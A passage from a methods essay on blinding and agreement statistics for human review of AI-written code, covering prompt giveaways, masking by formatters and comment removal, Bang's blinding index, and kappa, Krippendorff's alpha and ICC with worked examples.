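Words copied from the prompt are the clearest giveaway, and there is some reason to expect them. In about 95% of the cases that Xu and colleagues examined by hand, ChatGPT took a function's name from the description in its prompt. A remark about how long the code will be used differs from a description of a function, but a model could similarly copy it into a comment. Kadam similarly says that raters could recognise the planning comments that some techniques leave in code.

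A few giveaways bias the ratings only slightly. Suppose that 20 of the 60 production programs contain the words "production-ready", and that reviewers guess at random on all other programs. They would then attribute two thirds of the production programs and half of the throwaway programs to the production prompt. The bias would be 0.3 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 0.05 points.

The bias would double to 0.10 if reviewers saw the two programs for each task side by side. A giveaway in one program would then identify the other as well, so reviewers would attribute only a third of the throwaway programs to the production prompt.

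Both calculations assume that reviewers know the two prompts. Reviewers who know only that they are rating programs could not tell which prompt produced a program, although the words "production-ready" might still raise their expectations.

Error handling and file layout are a harder problem because they are part of what the team wants to measure. If the production prompt leads the model to handle errors properly, the code is more maintainable, and reviewers should score it higher. The better error handling may also help them guess the prompt correctly. Correct guesses would then result from the difference in quality and would not show that knowing the prompt had distorted the scores.

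Features that hint at the prompt, such as logging and separate files, can also mislead reviewers about quality. A program that splits a 20-line job across four files and logs every step looks like production code but may be harder to maintain than a short script. A reviewer who gives it a high score might have inferred the prompt and expected good work, or might believe that logging and separate files are always good. Removing these features would make the prompt harder to guess, but it would also remove much of the effect the team set out to study.

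## Hiding the source and testing whether it stayed hidden

"Blinded review" can mean several things, because an experimenter can hide different facts from different people. In the invented example, reviewers might not know that a model wrote the programs, or they might know this but not which prompt produced each program.

### Levels of blinding

| Who is blind, and to what | Threat this removes | In the invented example |
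|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, to the author | Expectations about people or machines, such as trust in senior engineers | No names, job titles or AI labels |
| Reviewer, to the model | The model's reputation | Nobody names the model |
| Reviewer, to the condition | Expectations about a prompt or tool | Nobody says which prompt produced which program |
| Reviewer, to the hypothesis | Scoring that helps or resists the result the researchers hope for | Reviewers hear only that they are rating maintainability |
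| Analyst, to the condition | Choices about the data that favour one result | The prompts are called X and Y until the analysis is final |

Hiding the hypothesis from reviewers takes almost no effort. It also limits the damage from leakage, because reviewers who don't know the two prompts cannot match a program to one of them.

Analysts need blinding too, because they make choices such as whether to drop a reviewer who gave every program a 3. If they can see which choice helps the production prompt, they may favour it unintentionally. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested how well Claude models catch faulty patches. Their plan allowed a blinded look at the data after 30 faulty patches to decide whether to enlarge the sample. Relabelling the conditions as X and Y is not always enough to blind an analyst. For example, if the data include program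 length and production programs are much longer, the analyst can work out which condition is which.

### Descriptions, signatures and stray files

Blinding fails if the item itself reveals its source, so experimenters edit, or mask, the items first. Titles, descriptions and commit messages are the place to start, because in Ghaleb's tests they identified coding agents much better than the code did. The experimenter can replace them with one neutral description of the task. This loses little when reviewers are rating only the code, but they can no longer rate how well the author explained the change.

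Schmalbach (2026) ran into this limit in *Software Delegation Contracts*, which compared coding agents given an ordinary request with agents given a detailed contract that also said what to report back. The language-model reviewers saw the same task description in both conditions. Schmalbach removed revealing file paths and gave the items new codes and a new order in each of three rounds.

But the reviewers also had to read and rate the agents' reports. These averaged 769 characters after an ordinary request and 1,661 under a contract. Only 7% of the reports after an ordinary request listed the changed files with reasons, compared with 93% of those under a contract. A reviewer could have noticed the two kinds of report without seeing a label.

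The next things to remove are signatures, such as a tool's name, and anything a model left behind by accident. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, asked GPT-5 which of two short Python programs came from Codestral, another model. Codestral had left a stray formatting marker in 79 of its 257 answers. GPT-5 was right on 72.2% of the programs with the marker and on 50.0% of the rest, so the marker accounted for all of its success above chance.

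Standard notices in code can also mislead. *Droid* (2025) describes a detector that classified an AI-generated program as human-written, apparently because the program contained a comment about its licence.

Leftover files can also be faults, since someone has to delete a forgotten debugging script before merging the patch. Removing such files, as METR did, makes the agent's work look cleaner than it was. The experimenter can keep this information by counting the files before removing them and reporting the count separately.

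### Formatting

A code formatter standardizes spacing, line breaks and similar details without changing what the program does. In *ChatGPT Code Detection*, Oedingen, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024) measured how well Black, a widely used formatter, hides whether a person or GPT-3.5 wrote a piece of Python code. They collected solutions from both, kept those that passed the tests, and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. On new problems, the best classifier was right 98.28% of the time with the original code and 93.98% after the researchers had run all the code through Black.

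Some classifiers saw only seven measures of layout, such as the number of empty lines and the length of the longest line. The best of these fell from 88.5% to 80.5%. Some signal survived because layout depends partly on how a program works. A deeply nested loop, for example, has more indentation under any formatter.

Oedingen and colleagues warn that a different formatter might give different results. But the finding seems to hold for newer models, since *From Tokens to Files* reports a similarly small drop for a detector tested on code by models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

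These results concern classifiers, and people may not use layout. When Oedingen and colleagues asked 20 people without training to sort 20 snippets by source, they averaged 48.7% accuracy, so running a formatter first would probably have made little difference. A formatter is still worth using. Many projects format their code automatically, so future maintainers would rarely have to work with the original layout.

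### Comments

Comments are the hardest case, because they can reveal the source and are also part of what makes code maintainable.

Removing comments does little to stop a trained classifier. When Xu and colleagues removed them, their classifier's F1 score fell only from 0.992 to 0.973 in Python and from 0.968 to 0.964 in Java. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) reports average AUCs of 0.94 and 0.91 for code without comments on two sets of problems. *LLMSniffer* (2026) removes comments to keep its classifier from relying on superficial cues.

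Reviewers may depend more than classifiers do on obvious cues like comments. Barkhordar and Thapa provide some indirect evidence from a test of much heavier masking. They removed comments and type annotations (notes on what kind of data a function takes), replaced local names with v0, v1 and so on, and standardised the layout. The programs passed the same tests as before.

A trained classifier could still identify which of two masked programs a given model had written, with 93–96% accuracy on pairs that included GPT-5 and 58–83% on other pairs. Language models not trained for the task did much worse. Ten of their twelve results were statistically indistinguishable from chance, and the other two reflected length differences that masking had not removed. Human reviewers may perform more like the untrained models than the classifier, but Barkhordar and Thapa did not test people.

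Masking this heavy would ruin a study of maintainability. Readers can learn nothing from a name like v0, and for some pairs of models the masking made about a third of the program pairs identical.

Masking also changed which programs the judge preferred. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better of two unlabelled programs, it preferred Claude Haiku 4.5's to DeepSeek-V3's 63.4% of the time before masking, and 48.9% of the time afterwards on the pairs that still differed. The judge had been told to disregard comments, but nearly all of Claude Haiku's programs had included a written description before masking. The judge may have had an unjustified preference for documentation, or the documented programs may have been easier to understand, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

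For a study of maintainability, the least damaging option is probably to keep the comments and delete only words that name a source or repeat the prompt, such as "production-ready". Rewriting every comment in one style would hide more, but the rewriter might improve a poor comment or introduce a mistake. Barkhordar and Thapa also cite work on prose in which paraphrasing made authors harder to identify but left the paraphraser's own style in the text.

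A team with enough reviewers could have a second group rate the programs without comments. Suppose the production programs lead by 0.35 points with comments and by 0.15 without them. The 0.15 lead does not depend on comments. The other 0.20 could be the real value of the comments, bias from what they reveal, or both.

### Adding human-written code

The experimenter can also mix in code written by people, so that reviewers cannot assume a model wrote everything. A shared belief about the source can shrink the gap between good and bad items, as Nahar and colleagues found with comments on news stories.

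Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, compared how people and models had categorised teachers' messages. An expert judged 855 pairs of answers without knowing their source. In 555 pairs one answer came from a person and one from a model, but 210 pairs came from two models and 85 from two people, so the expert could not assume that each pair contained one of each. The same method can hide information other than the source. Shen and colleagues mixed 27 reviews that had wrongly rejected a correct patch with 27 that had rejected a faulty one, so that the coders could not tell which reviews were mistaken.

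Mixing in human-written items takes up reviewers' time and hides nothing if the human-written ones are easy to spot. They need to come from programmers of suitable skill who solved the same tasks, and reviewers may recognise code copied from a well-known project. Mixing also doesn't hide which model or prompt produced the other items.

### Asking reviewers to guess

Masking can fail in unexpected ways, so it is worth testing. The usual test is to ask reviewers where they think each item came from.

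The question that asks reviewers to guess the source should allow "don't know". The developers in Xu and colleagues' study had to answer "ChatGPT" or "Human", so a random guess was recorded the same way as a firm belief. The question should also ask how confident reviewers are, because a firm belief is more likely to affect a score. *Drug-Free Noninvasive Thermal Nerve Block*, a trial of a medical device, covers both the guess and the confidence in one question, with five answers running from "I strongly believe treatment is a sham" through "I do not know" to a strong belief that the treatment is real. Code reviewers could use the same scale to say which of the two prompts they think produced the code.

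Some people who answer "don't know" may still have a hunch. *A New Approach to Assess Blinding for Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Treatment* collected further data from these participants and analysed the results with and without it.

Medical researchers often summarise the guesses with Bang's blinding index, which they calculate separately for each condition:

index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all answers.

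The index is 1 if every guess is right, −1 if every guess is wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses are equally common. "Don't know" answers count only in the denominator, so they pull the index towards 0.

Xu and colleagues' published error rates are enough to calculate the index, assuming every developer answered every question. The developers were right in 41.14% of their answers about ChatGPT functions and wrong in 58.86%, giving an index of −0.18. For human functions, they were right in 58.41% and wrong in 41.59%, giving +0.17. They tended to answer "human" for both kinds of function, which their overall accuracy of about 50% does not show.

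The two indices together show how much the guesses bias a comparison. Suppose that reviewers add *d*/2 points to a program when they attribute it to condition A, subtract *d*/2 when they attribute it to condition B, and change nothing when they don't know. Then

bias = *d* × (index for A + index for B) / 2.

If nobody answers "don't know", this gives the same result as the earlier formula, *d* × (*h* − *f*). The table applies it to three sets of guesses, including those by the teachers who tried to recognise ChatGPT's solutions to programming assignments.

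| Who guessed | Index for each condition | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Developers reading functions | ChatGPT −0.18, human +0.17 | About 0 |
| Teachers reading assignments | ChatGPT +0.38, student +0.56 | 0.47 |
| Patients in an acupuncture trial | Real +0.50, sham −0.60 | −0.05 |

The acupuncture figures come from *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, which uses the trial to criticise Bang's index. Most patients in both groups believed they had received real acupuncture. Bang's index is far from 0 in each group, but the guesses hardly depended on the treatment, so the blinding had worked. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network* calls this pattern "wishful thinking" and also allows that the blinding may have succeeded. Using the sum of the two indices avoids wrongly concluding that the blinding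 failed.

Strongly negative indices in both conditions are a bad sign, even though nearly every guess is wrong. In Barkhordar and Thapa's experiment, GPT-5.3-Codex was shown pairs of programs, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When asked which was Claude's, it was right only 7.8% of the time, and when asked which was Gemini's, 31.1%. It could tell the two styles apart but usually attached the wrong names, perhaps because it associated documented code with Claude. A reviewer who did this would judge each model's code by the other model's reputation.

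There is no natural cut-off for a successful blind. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* treats an index between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing, while other researchers accept values up to 0.30. In the invented example, where *d* is 0.3 points, an index of 0.2 for both prompts would mean a bias of 0.06 points, nearly a third of the true difference of 0.2. With 60 independent answers for each prompt, sampling error adds a margin of about 0.05 points either way to the estimate of the bias.

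Calculating the indices for each reviewer also helps, since the teachers' accuracy varied widely. *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back* reports guesses by the three people who assessed patients in a trial. Their combined indices were close to 0, at 0.09 for treated patients and −0.10 for the others. But one assessor answered "I do not know" every time, and another had indices of 0.27 and −0.23, which suggests a tendency to answer "treated".

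### When a correct guess comes from real quality

Mostly correct guesses are hard to interpret, because reviewers may have recognised the production programs by their real quality and scored them accurately.

This problem is worse when reviewers have to guess the source before scoring, because they settle on an answer and then score the program with it in mind. In their experiment, Butler and colleagues began the questions about each snippet by asking for its author's job level, and that level affected ratings of the code. They did not ask about AI use, which had no detectable effect. Asking about job level may have increased its effect.

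Asking after scoring avoids this, but the score can then influence the guess. A reviewer who has just given a program a 5 may guess "production" for that reason. If the question follows every item, reviewers will also start looking for clues to the source in the next one. The best compromise is probably to finish all the scoring, then show reviewers a random sample of the items again and ask about those. This prevents the guesses from changing the scores, although reviewers can still base their guesses on the scores they gave.

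Reviewers can also say what gave the source away. "A comment mentions production" suggests a leak, while "it handles malformed lines properly" suggests real quality. Some cues, such as long comments, could be either. These answers help find words to mask, but reviewers are not always aware of what influenced them.

Another check, which can badly mislead, is to re-analyse only the items whose source the reviewers guessed wrongly. The reasoning is that if the production programs still score higher, correct guesses cannot be the cause. Suppose that unbiased reviewers give every program either a 2 or a 4, with 33 of the 60 production programs and 27 of the 60 throwaway ones getting a 4. If the reviewers then guess "production" for every program that got a 4, the only production programs left in the re-analysis are ones that got a 2.

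| Programs included | Average for production | Average for throwaway | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Guessed correctly (66) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Guessed wrongly (54) | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Guessed to be "production" (60) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The true difference is 0.2, but the wrongly guessed programs make the production prompt look 2 points worse. The guesses depend on the scores, so selecting programs by guess also selects them by score. Comparing only programs that received the same guess gives a difference of zero, and the team might wrongly conclude that the reviewers' beliefs explained the whole effect. Real guesses would depend less strictly on scores, which would reduce the distortion but not remove it.

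A more reliable test is to change the clue itself. The team could delete the words "production-ready" from the programs that contain them, then show the edited versions to a random half of the reviewers and the originals to the rest. The programs would otherwise be identical, so any difference in average score beyond chance would come from the words. Detecting a small effect this way would take about as many ratings as detecting one by swapping labels.

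Removing clues to the code's source works only when it doesn't make the program better or worse. Changing the error handling or file layout would affect its quality, so for those clues the best protection is to hide the hypothesis from the reviewers.

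## What the agreement coefficients measure

Hiding where the code came from protects scores from one kind of bias, but blinded reviewers can still disagree. Researchers usually summarise how much the reviewers agree in a single number, called an agreement coefficient. Several coefficients are in common use, and they can give very different values for the same ratings.

If one reviewer scores four programs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, they never give a program the same score, but they rank the programs identically and put the same gaps between them. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, a plan for a review of methods, uses "agreement" to mean the degree to which scores are identical, and distinguishes it from reliability. Despite their name, most agreement coefficients are closer to measures of reliability, because they compare the disagreement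 between reviewers with the variation across all the ratings.

### Accept-or-reject decisions

Percentage agreement is the share of items that two reviewers put in the same category. It is easy to understand but hard to interpret because it has no meaningful zero, as *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) points out. Two reviewers who tossed coins would agree on about half of their accept-or-reject decisions, and two who picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would agree on about a fifth of them.

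Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is the rate at which the two reviewers would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but chose which patches to accept at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance.

The table shows two invented sets of 100 patches. In both, the reviewers agree on 85.

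| | Mostly good patches | Mixed patches |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 80 | 43 |
| Both reject | 5 | 42 |
| Only reviewer A accepts | 8 | 8 |
| Only reviewer B accepts | 7 | 7 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Expected agreement | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |

In the mostly good set, A accepts 88% of the patches and B accepts 87%. By chance alone they would both accept 0.88 × 0.87 = 77% and both reject 0.12 × 0.13 = 2%, so they would agree on about 78%. Their agreement could exceed chance by at most about 22 percentage points, and it exceeds chance by less than a third of that. In the mixed set, they would agree on only 50% by chance. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives a similar medical example. Two rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 cases in each of two sets, but kappa is 0.63 in the set where they saw disease progression in 37% of cases and lower in the set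 where they saw it in 80%.

Careful reviewers can have a low kappa when most of the patches are good. Suppose that two reviewers each independently misjudge 8% of good patches and 8% of bad ones. They will agree on about 85% of patches whatever the mix of good and bad. Their kappa, however, will be about 0.71 if half the patches are good and about 0.31 if 95% are. In the second case, for every 100 patches, each reviewer wrongly rejects about 7.6 good ones and rightly rejects about 4.6 bad ones, so most rejections are mistakes even though about 92% of all judgments are correct.

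When most patches are good, a low kappa is a sign that the reviewers do not reliably identify the bad ones. Reporting agreement separately for each verdict makes this clearer. In the mostly good set, A rejects 12 patches and B rejects 13. Of these 25 rejections, 10 (40%) match the other reviewer's verdict, compared with 91% of acceptances.

Some researchers prefer a coefficient that is less sensitive to a dominant category. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports one such coefficient, Gwet's AC2, because only about 10% of the assignments in its experiment were graded below B−. The unweighted version, AC1, is 0.81 for the mostly good patches and 0.70 for the mixed ones. The 0.81 fairly describes how often the reviewers agree overall, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether they can find the bad patches.

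### Ordered scores

On a scale from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps as worse:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement).

The usual quadratic weights are the squared gaps between two ratings, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16.

The choice of weights can change the result substantially. In an example by Hayes and Krippendorff, five people used a four-point scale to rate how competitive newspaper articles made an election candidate look. When they disagreed, their ratings mostly differed by only one step. The coefficient was 0.76 when it took account of the scale's order and 0.48 when it ignored it. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents. Five used an unweighted coefficient on an ordered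 scale, and another 26 reported no chance-corrected coefficient. Caban chose papers to cover known types of failure, so such problems may be less common in the field as a whole.

### Many reviewers and missing ratings

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of reviewers, even if some of them skip items:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

The observed disagreement compares scores given to the same item, and the expected disagreement compares scores drawn at random from all items. The simplest example in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) has two observers who sort ten items into 0 or 1 and disagree on four. Their 20 scores contain fourteen 0s and six 1s, so two scores drawn at random would differ 44.2% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095. It is close to zero because the observers agree on 60% of the items,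 only slightly more than the 56% expected by chance.

For other scales, the researcher changes how alpha measures the difference between two scores. For categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores, alpha uses the squared difference. For ordered scores, the distance depends on how many ratings lie between the two scores, so a step between two heavily used scores counts for more than a step between two rarely used ones.

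Another of Krippendorff's examples has four observers and 12 items, with 7 of the 48 scores missing. One item has only one score, which is dropped because there is nothing to compare it with, but the rest of the data are used. Alpha is 0.74 if the scores are treated as categories, 0.82 as ranks and 0.85 as numbers.

Hayes and Krippendorff recommend alpha even for two reviewers, because kappa can be higher when one reviewer is consistently stricter than the other. Suppose two reviewers both accept 40 patches, both reject 30 and disagree on 30. If each accepts 15 of the disputed patches, kappa is 0.39. If one of them accepts all 30, kappa rises to 0.44, because their different acceptance rates lower the expected agreement. Alpha is 0.40 in both cases. Krippendorff invented alpha and so has an interest in recommending it, but the criticism is correct. The effect on kappa is small in this example,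 however, and alpha is just as sensitive as kappa to a dominant category. For the two sets of patches in the table, alpha is 0.32 and 0.70.

### Numerical scores

The intraclass correlation (ICC) starts from a model of each score:

score = overall average + item's quality + reviewer's leniency + remaining scatter.

It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe two forms for reviewers who differ in leniency:

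absolute agreement = item variance / (item variance + leniency variance + scatter variance)

consistency = item variance / (item variance + scatter variance).

When one reviewer scores four programs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the consistency form of the intraclass correlation is 1 and the absolute-agreement form is 0.77. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both if they differ noticeably, because the gap shows how much reviewers differ in leniency.

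Which form matters more depends on how the researchers will use the scores. In the invented experiment with throwaway and production prompts, differences in leniency cancel out if every reviewer rates both programs for each task, so consistency matters more. If different reviewers rate the two programs, or if the researchers want to keep only programs that score at least 4, leniency affects the result and they need absolute agreement.

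The table gives a reasonable default for each kind of data. It broadly follows Caban's rules.

| Ratings | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject, the same two reviewers throughout | Cohen's kappa, with agreement on each verdict |
| Ordered scores, the same two reviewers throughout | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
| Three or more reviewers, or missing ratings | Krippendorff's alpha, with a difference measure that suits the scale |
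| Scores that the analysis will average, no missing ratings | ICC |

A 1–5 score could fall under more than one row. A team that averages such scores already assumes that the steps between them are equal, so it can use the ICC without making a further assumption about spacing. Messer and colleagues had planned to use Fleiss' kappa, which handles several reviewers but treats categories as unordered and requires complete data. They switched to alpha because letter grades have an order and only four graders marked each assignment.

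### One reviewer or an average of several

The average of several reviewers' scores is more reliable than one reviewer's score. Averaging over *k* reviewers leaves the real differences between items unchanged but divides the scatter variance by *k*. If *r* is the reliability of one reviewer, the reliability of the average is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. It assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent and that their reliability is similar.

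*Vision2Code* (Periasami, Wang and Dhingra, 2026) tests how well models write code that reproduces an image. Four annotators compared 180 original images with the images the generated code produced, scoring each pair from 0 to 5. The absolute-agreement ICC was 0.753 for one annotator and 0.924 for the mean of four. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same value for four annotators: 4 × 0.753 / (1 + 3 × 0.753) = 0.924.

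These annotators judged images, not the code that produced them. Anyone can check whether a chart has the right labels by comparing the two images, so the agreement coefficients don't indicate how reliably experts rate maintainability. If one reviewer's reliability were 0.30, the average of four reviewers' ratings would have a reliability of only 0.63, and exceeding 0.80 would take ten reviewers.

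A paper should therefore state which of the two reliabilities it reports and use the one that matches its analysis. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of how surgeons score scans, mainly reports the reliability of an average because its authors expect several people to score each scan. If four reviewers rate a trial batch of programs but only one rates each program in the main experiment, reporting the reliability of the four-person average would make the main data look much more reliable than they are.

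### Verbal labels and cut-offs

Many papers translate a coefficient into a word, but the scales for doing so conflict. On the most common scale, by Landis and Koch, a kappa above 0.41 is "moderate" and one above 0.61 is "substantial". On the scale in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, "moderate" begins at 0.60, so a kappa of 0.55 is "weak". Caban argues that the Landis and Koch scale has no special authority for evaluating AI, since it came from behavioural research.

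Scales for interpreting the ICC also differ. A value of 0.70 is "good" on Cicchetti's scale, which the study of scans uses, but "moderate" on Koo and Li's, which appears in *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour*.

Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter and are tied to how researchers may use the data. As Messer and colleagues summarise them, an alpha above 0.800 is acceptable, and one between 0.667 and 0.800 supports only tentative conclusions. Caban suggests 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. It is sensible to require a higher threshold when the consequences are greater, though the exact numbers are conventions.

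A coefficient is also only an estimate. The 0.76 from the newspaper example had a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.81. Hayes and Krippendorff estimated about a 95% chance that the true value was below 0.80 and about a 1% chance that it was below 0.70. They also dismiss the common test of whether agreement is better than chance, because data can pass it and still be far too unreliable to use.

An agreement coefficient depends on how different the items are, so neither a label nor a cut-off can show whether a particular experiment is informative. Suppose one reviewer's scatter has a standard deviation of 1 point, as in the earlier calculation for the two prompts, and all reviewers are equally lenient. If true maintainability also has a standard deviation of 1 across the programs, the ICC is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. If the programs are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ICC falls to 0.25/(0.25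 + 1) = 0.20.

The comparison between prompts would be equally precise in both cases, because its precision depends on the scatter and the number of ratings. Sixteen blinded reviewers would still estimate the true difference fairly closely, even though an ICC of 0.20 is "poor" on both scales. The team could raise the ICC by adding a few very bad programs, but this would not help it compare the prompts. An experiment needs more ratings when there is more scatter, but the number also depends on the size of the effect the team is looking for.

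A high coefficient does not rule out bias. If all reviewers can see the prompts and each adds 0.3 points to the production programs, they disagree no more than before. The shared bias makes the two groups of programs look more different, so the ICC may rise slightly.

### Common misuses

Researchers sometimes treat a small standard deviation as evidence of agreement. *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* surveyed nine developers about code in which a model had moved part of a long function into a new one. For each of five problems, they rated the original code and versions by three models on a scale from −2 to +2. The paper interprets the "relatively low standard deviations" for the best-rated model, Qwen2.5-Coder, as strong agreement among developers.

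The paper also reports quadratic-weighted kappa, which was much lower, averaging about 0.30 and ranging from 0.17 to 0.52 across survey statements. For Qwen2.5-Coder it was 0.24, the lowest of any model. Readability ratings for that model's code averaged 1.18 with a standard deviation of 0.50, so most of them must have been +1 or +2. Both findings can be true because the developers agreed that the code was good but not on which samples were better, much as the reviewers of mostly good patches agreed on few rejections.

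This does not overturn the survey's main result. If weighted kappa is a fair substitute for the ICC, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that a single-reviewer reliability of 0.30 rises to about 0.79 when nine reviewers' ratings are averaged. The original code averaged −0.13 for readability, far below Qwen2.5-Coder's 1.18. The difference between the other two models, which averaged 1.00 and 0.87, is much less certain, especially with only five problems.

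The survey's kappa is an average over pairs of developers. Caban considers this a misuse when the pairs rate the same items, because it mixes differences between pairs with agreement about the items. Other researchers recommend averaging the pairs when every rater judges every item, and *Diagnostic Performances of an Occupational Burnout Detection Method Designed for Healthcare Professionals* follows that advice. If reviewers use the scale in similar ways, the average is usually close to a coefficient for the whole group, so the choice to average matters less than confusing a small spread with reliability.

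Cronbach's alpha is confusing in a different way, partly because of its name. It is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha and equals the consistency ICC for the average of all the reviewers, as *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains. It ignores differences in leniency and increases with the number of reviewers. Nine reviewers with an individual consistency of 0.30 would have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.79, which a reader could easily mistake for close agreement. It is suitable if the analysis uses only the average and differences in leniency cancel out, but a study of AI-assisted rating discussed later reports it as inter-rater reliability.

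Calculating agreement after reviewers have discussed their scores also inflates the result. If the reviewers of the mostly good patches discussed the 15 they disagreed on and settled every one, kappa would rise from 0.31 to 1. This would not show that another pair would reach the same verdicts, since one reviewer may have given way to the other. Hayes and Krippendorff require reviewers to work independently for this reason. Discussion may still improve the final verdicts, and a team can use those in its analysis, but it should calculate the coefficient from the verdicts reviewers gave beforehand.

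## How well experts agree on maintainability and design

Agreement among raters of code quality ranges from barely better than chance to fairly good. Much of the evidence concerns human-written code. Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner (2020), in *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset*, asked 70 professionals to rate classes from nine Java projects, and Messer and colleagues had 28 students grade first-year programming assignments. Kadam provides the main figures for model-written code, and *VeeReview* covers a small set of pull requests by agents and humans.

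| Study | Reviewers | Code | Scale | Statistic | Result | Hidden from reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnappinger and colleagues | 70 professionals, at least three per class | 519 Java classes | Five statements, four levels of agreement | Pairs of ratings more than 5 steps apart in total | 17.2% | Everything except the code and its place in the project |
| Messer and colleagues | 28 students, four per assignment | 272 student assignments | Letter grades, F to A++ | Krippendorff's alpha | Correctness 0.22, elegance 0.10, documentation 0.06, readability 0.05 | Students' names |
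| Kadam | The author and an engineer | 383 model outputs | 1–5 | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.63 | Model, technique and automated scores |
| *VeeReview* | Two raters | 25 pull requests | Labels for development steps and their checks | Kappa | 0.15 | Whether an agent or a human was the author |

The rows are hard to compare directly because the reviewers, the code and the statistics all differ. The raters in *VeeReview* labelled pairs of a development step and its corresponding check, such as a requirement and its acceptance check, and did not judge maintainability.

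### Human-written code

Schnappinger and colleagues took their classes from five open-source and four commercial projects. Each expert read one class at a time and responded to five statements on a four-level scale with no neutral option. The statements were that the code was easy to read, its meaning was clear, it was complex, it should be split up, and it was maintainable overall.

The researchers then compared 2,872 pairs of ratings, each by two experts on the same class. In 73.4% of pairs, the experts gave different answers to at least one of the five statements. This percentage is high partly because each pair had five chances to differ. If two experts had a 77% chance of agreeing on each statement, independently of the others, they would still differ on at least one in about 73% of pairs.

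The 17.2% in the table is more informative. It is the share of pairs in which the experts' answers differed by more than one step per statement on average. Schnappinger and colleagues do not report a coefficient that corrects for chance, and chance agreement was probably high, because 78% of the classes were labelled favourably for overall maintainability. A rough calculation from those labels suggests that if the ratings were shuffled among the classes, between 27% and 39% of pairs would differ this much, depending on how strongly each expert's five answers were correlated. Large disagreements were therefore roughly half as common as they would be if the ratings were unrelated to the code.

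The students agreed much less. Messer and colleagues divided them into seven groups of four, and each group graded 40 versions of the same project, a Java simulation of predators and prey. "Code elegance" was the closest of the four grading criteria to design quality, since it covered things like using inheritance and avoiding duplicated code. Alpha for elegance averaged 0.099. The best group reached only 0.30 for elegance and 0.45 for correctness, and the worst group's alpha for correctness was slightly below zero.

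All of these graders were proficient in Java and 25 had programmed for more than five years, but they were not professional reviewers and most had never graded before. The assignments were beginners' work. The result shows that capable programmers can grade inconsistently with an ordinary rubric, though a panel of experienced maintainers could do better.

### Model-written code

Kadam's figures are the most encouraging. Kadam and the second rater, an engineer, had a weighted kappa of 0.63 on the 383 outputs they both scored. If weighted kappa is a fair substitute for the ICC, the average of three such reviewers' scores would have a reliability of about 0.84.

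Three more engineers then rated 114 of the outputs, and their agreement with the average of the first two raters was 0.57. If all five raters had shared one standard, each new engineer's agreement with that average should have been about 0.70, because an average of two ratings contains less scatter than a single rating. The shortfall may be due to chance, since 114 outputs is a small sample, but the first two raters may also have understood the rubric more similarly than engineers usually would.

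Other results show lower agreement. In the survey described earlier, in which nine developers rated refactored methods, weighted kappa averaged about 0.30. In *VeeReview*, kappa was no higher than 0.184 for any kind of step and check, below the minimum of 0.61 that the researchers had set. They had collected the labels to test an automated scorer, whose output did not match them, but the labels were so inconsistent that it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch came from the scorer's errors.

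### Concrete and vague criteria

Reviewers may disagree because the criteria are vague. The clearest test is to compare agreement across several criteria that the same people applied to the same items.

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) provide a second set of such figures in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. They used tests to judge whether code was correct, so their human ratings cover only 1,163 short written summaries of what a function does. Five models and the functions' original developers wrote the summaries. Nine people with master's degrees rated them, with three raters per summary, each scoring three qualities from 1 to 5.

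| Items | Criterion | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Student programs | Correctness | 0.22 |
| Student programs | Elegance | 0.10 |
| Student programs | Documentation | 0.06 |
| Student programs | Readability | 0.05 |
| Summaries of code | Adequacy of content | 0.81 (Java), 0.69 (Python) |
| Summaries of code | Fluency and understandability | 0.62 (Java), 0.56 (Python) |
| Summaries of code | Conciseness | 0.58 (Java), 0.57 (Python) |

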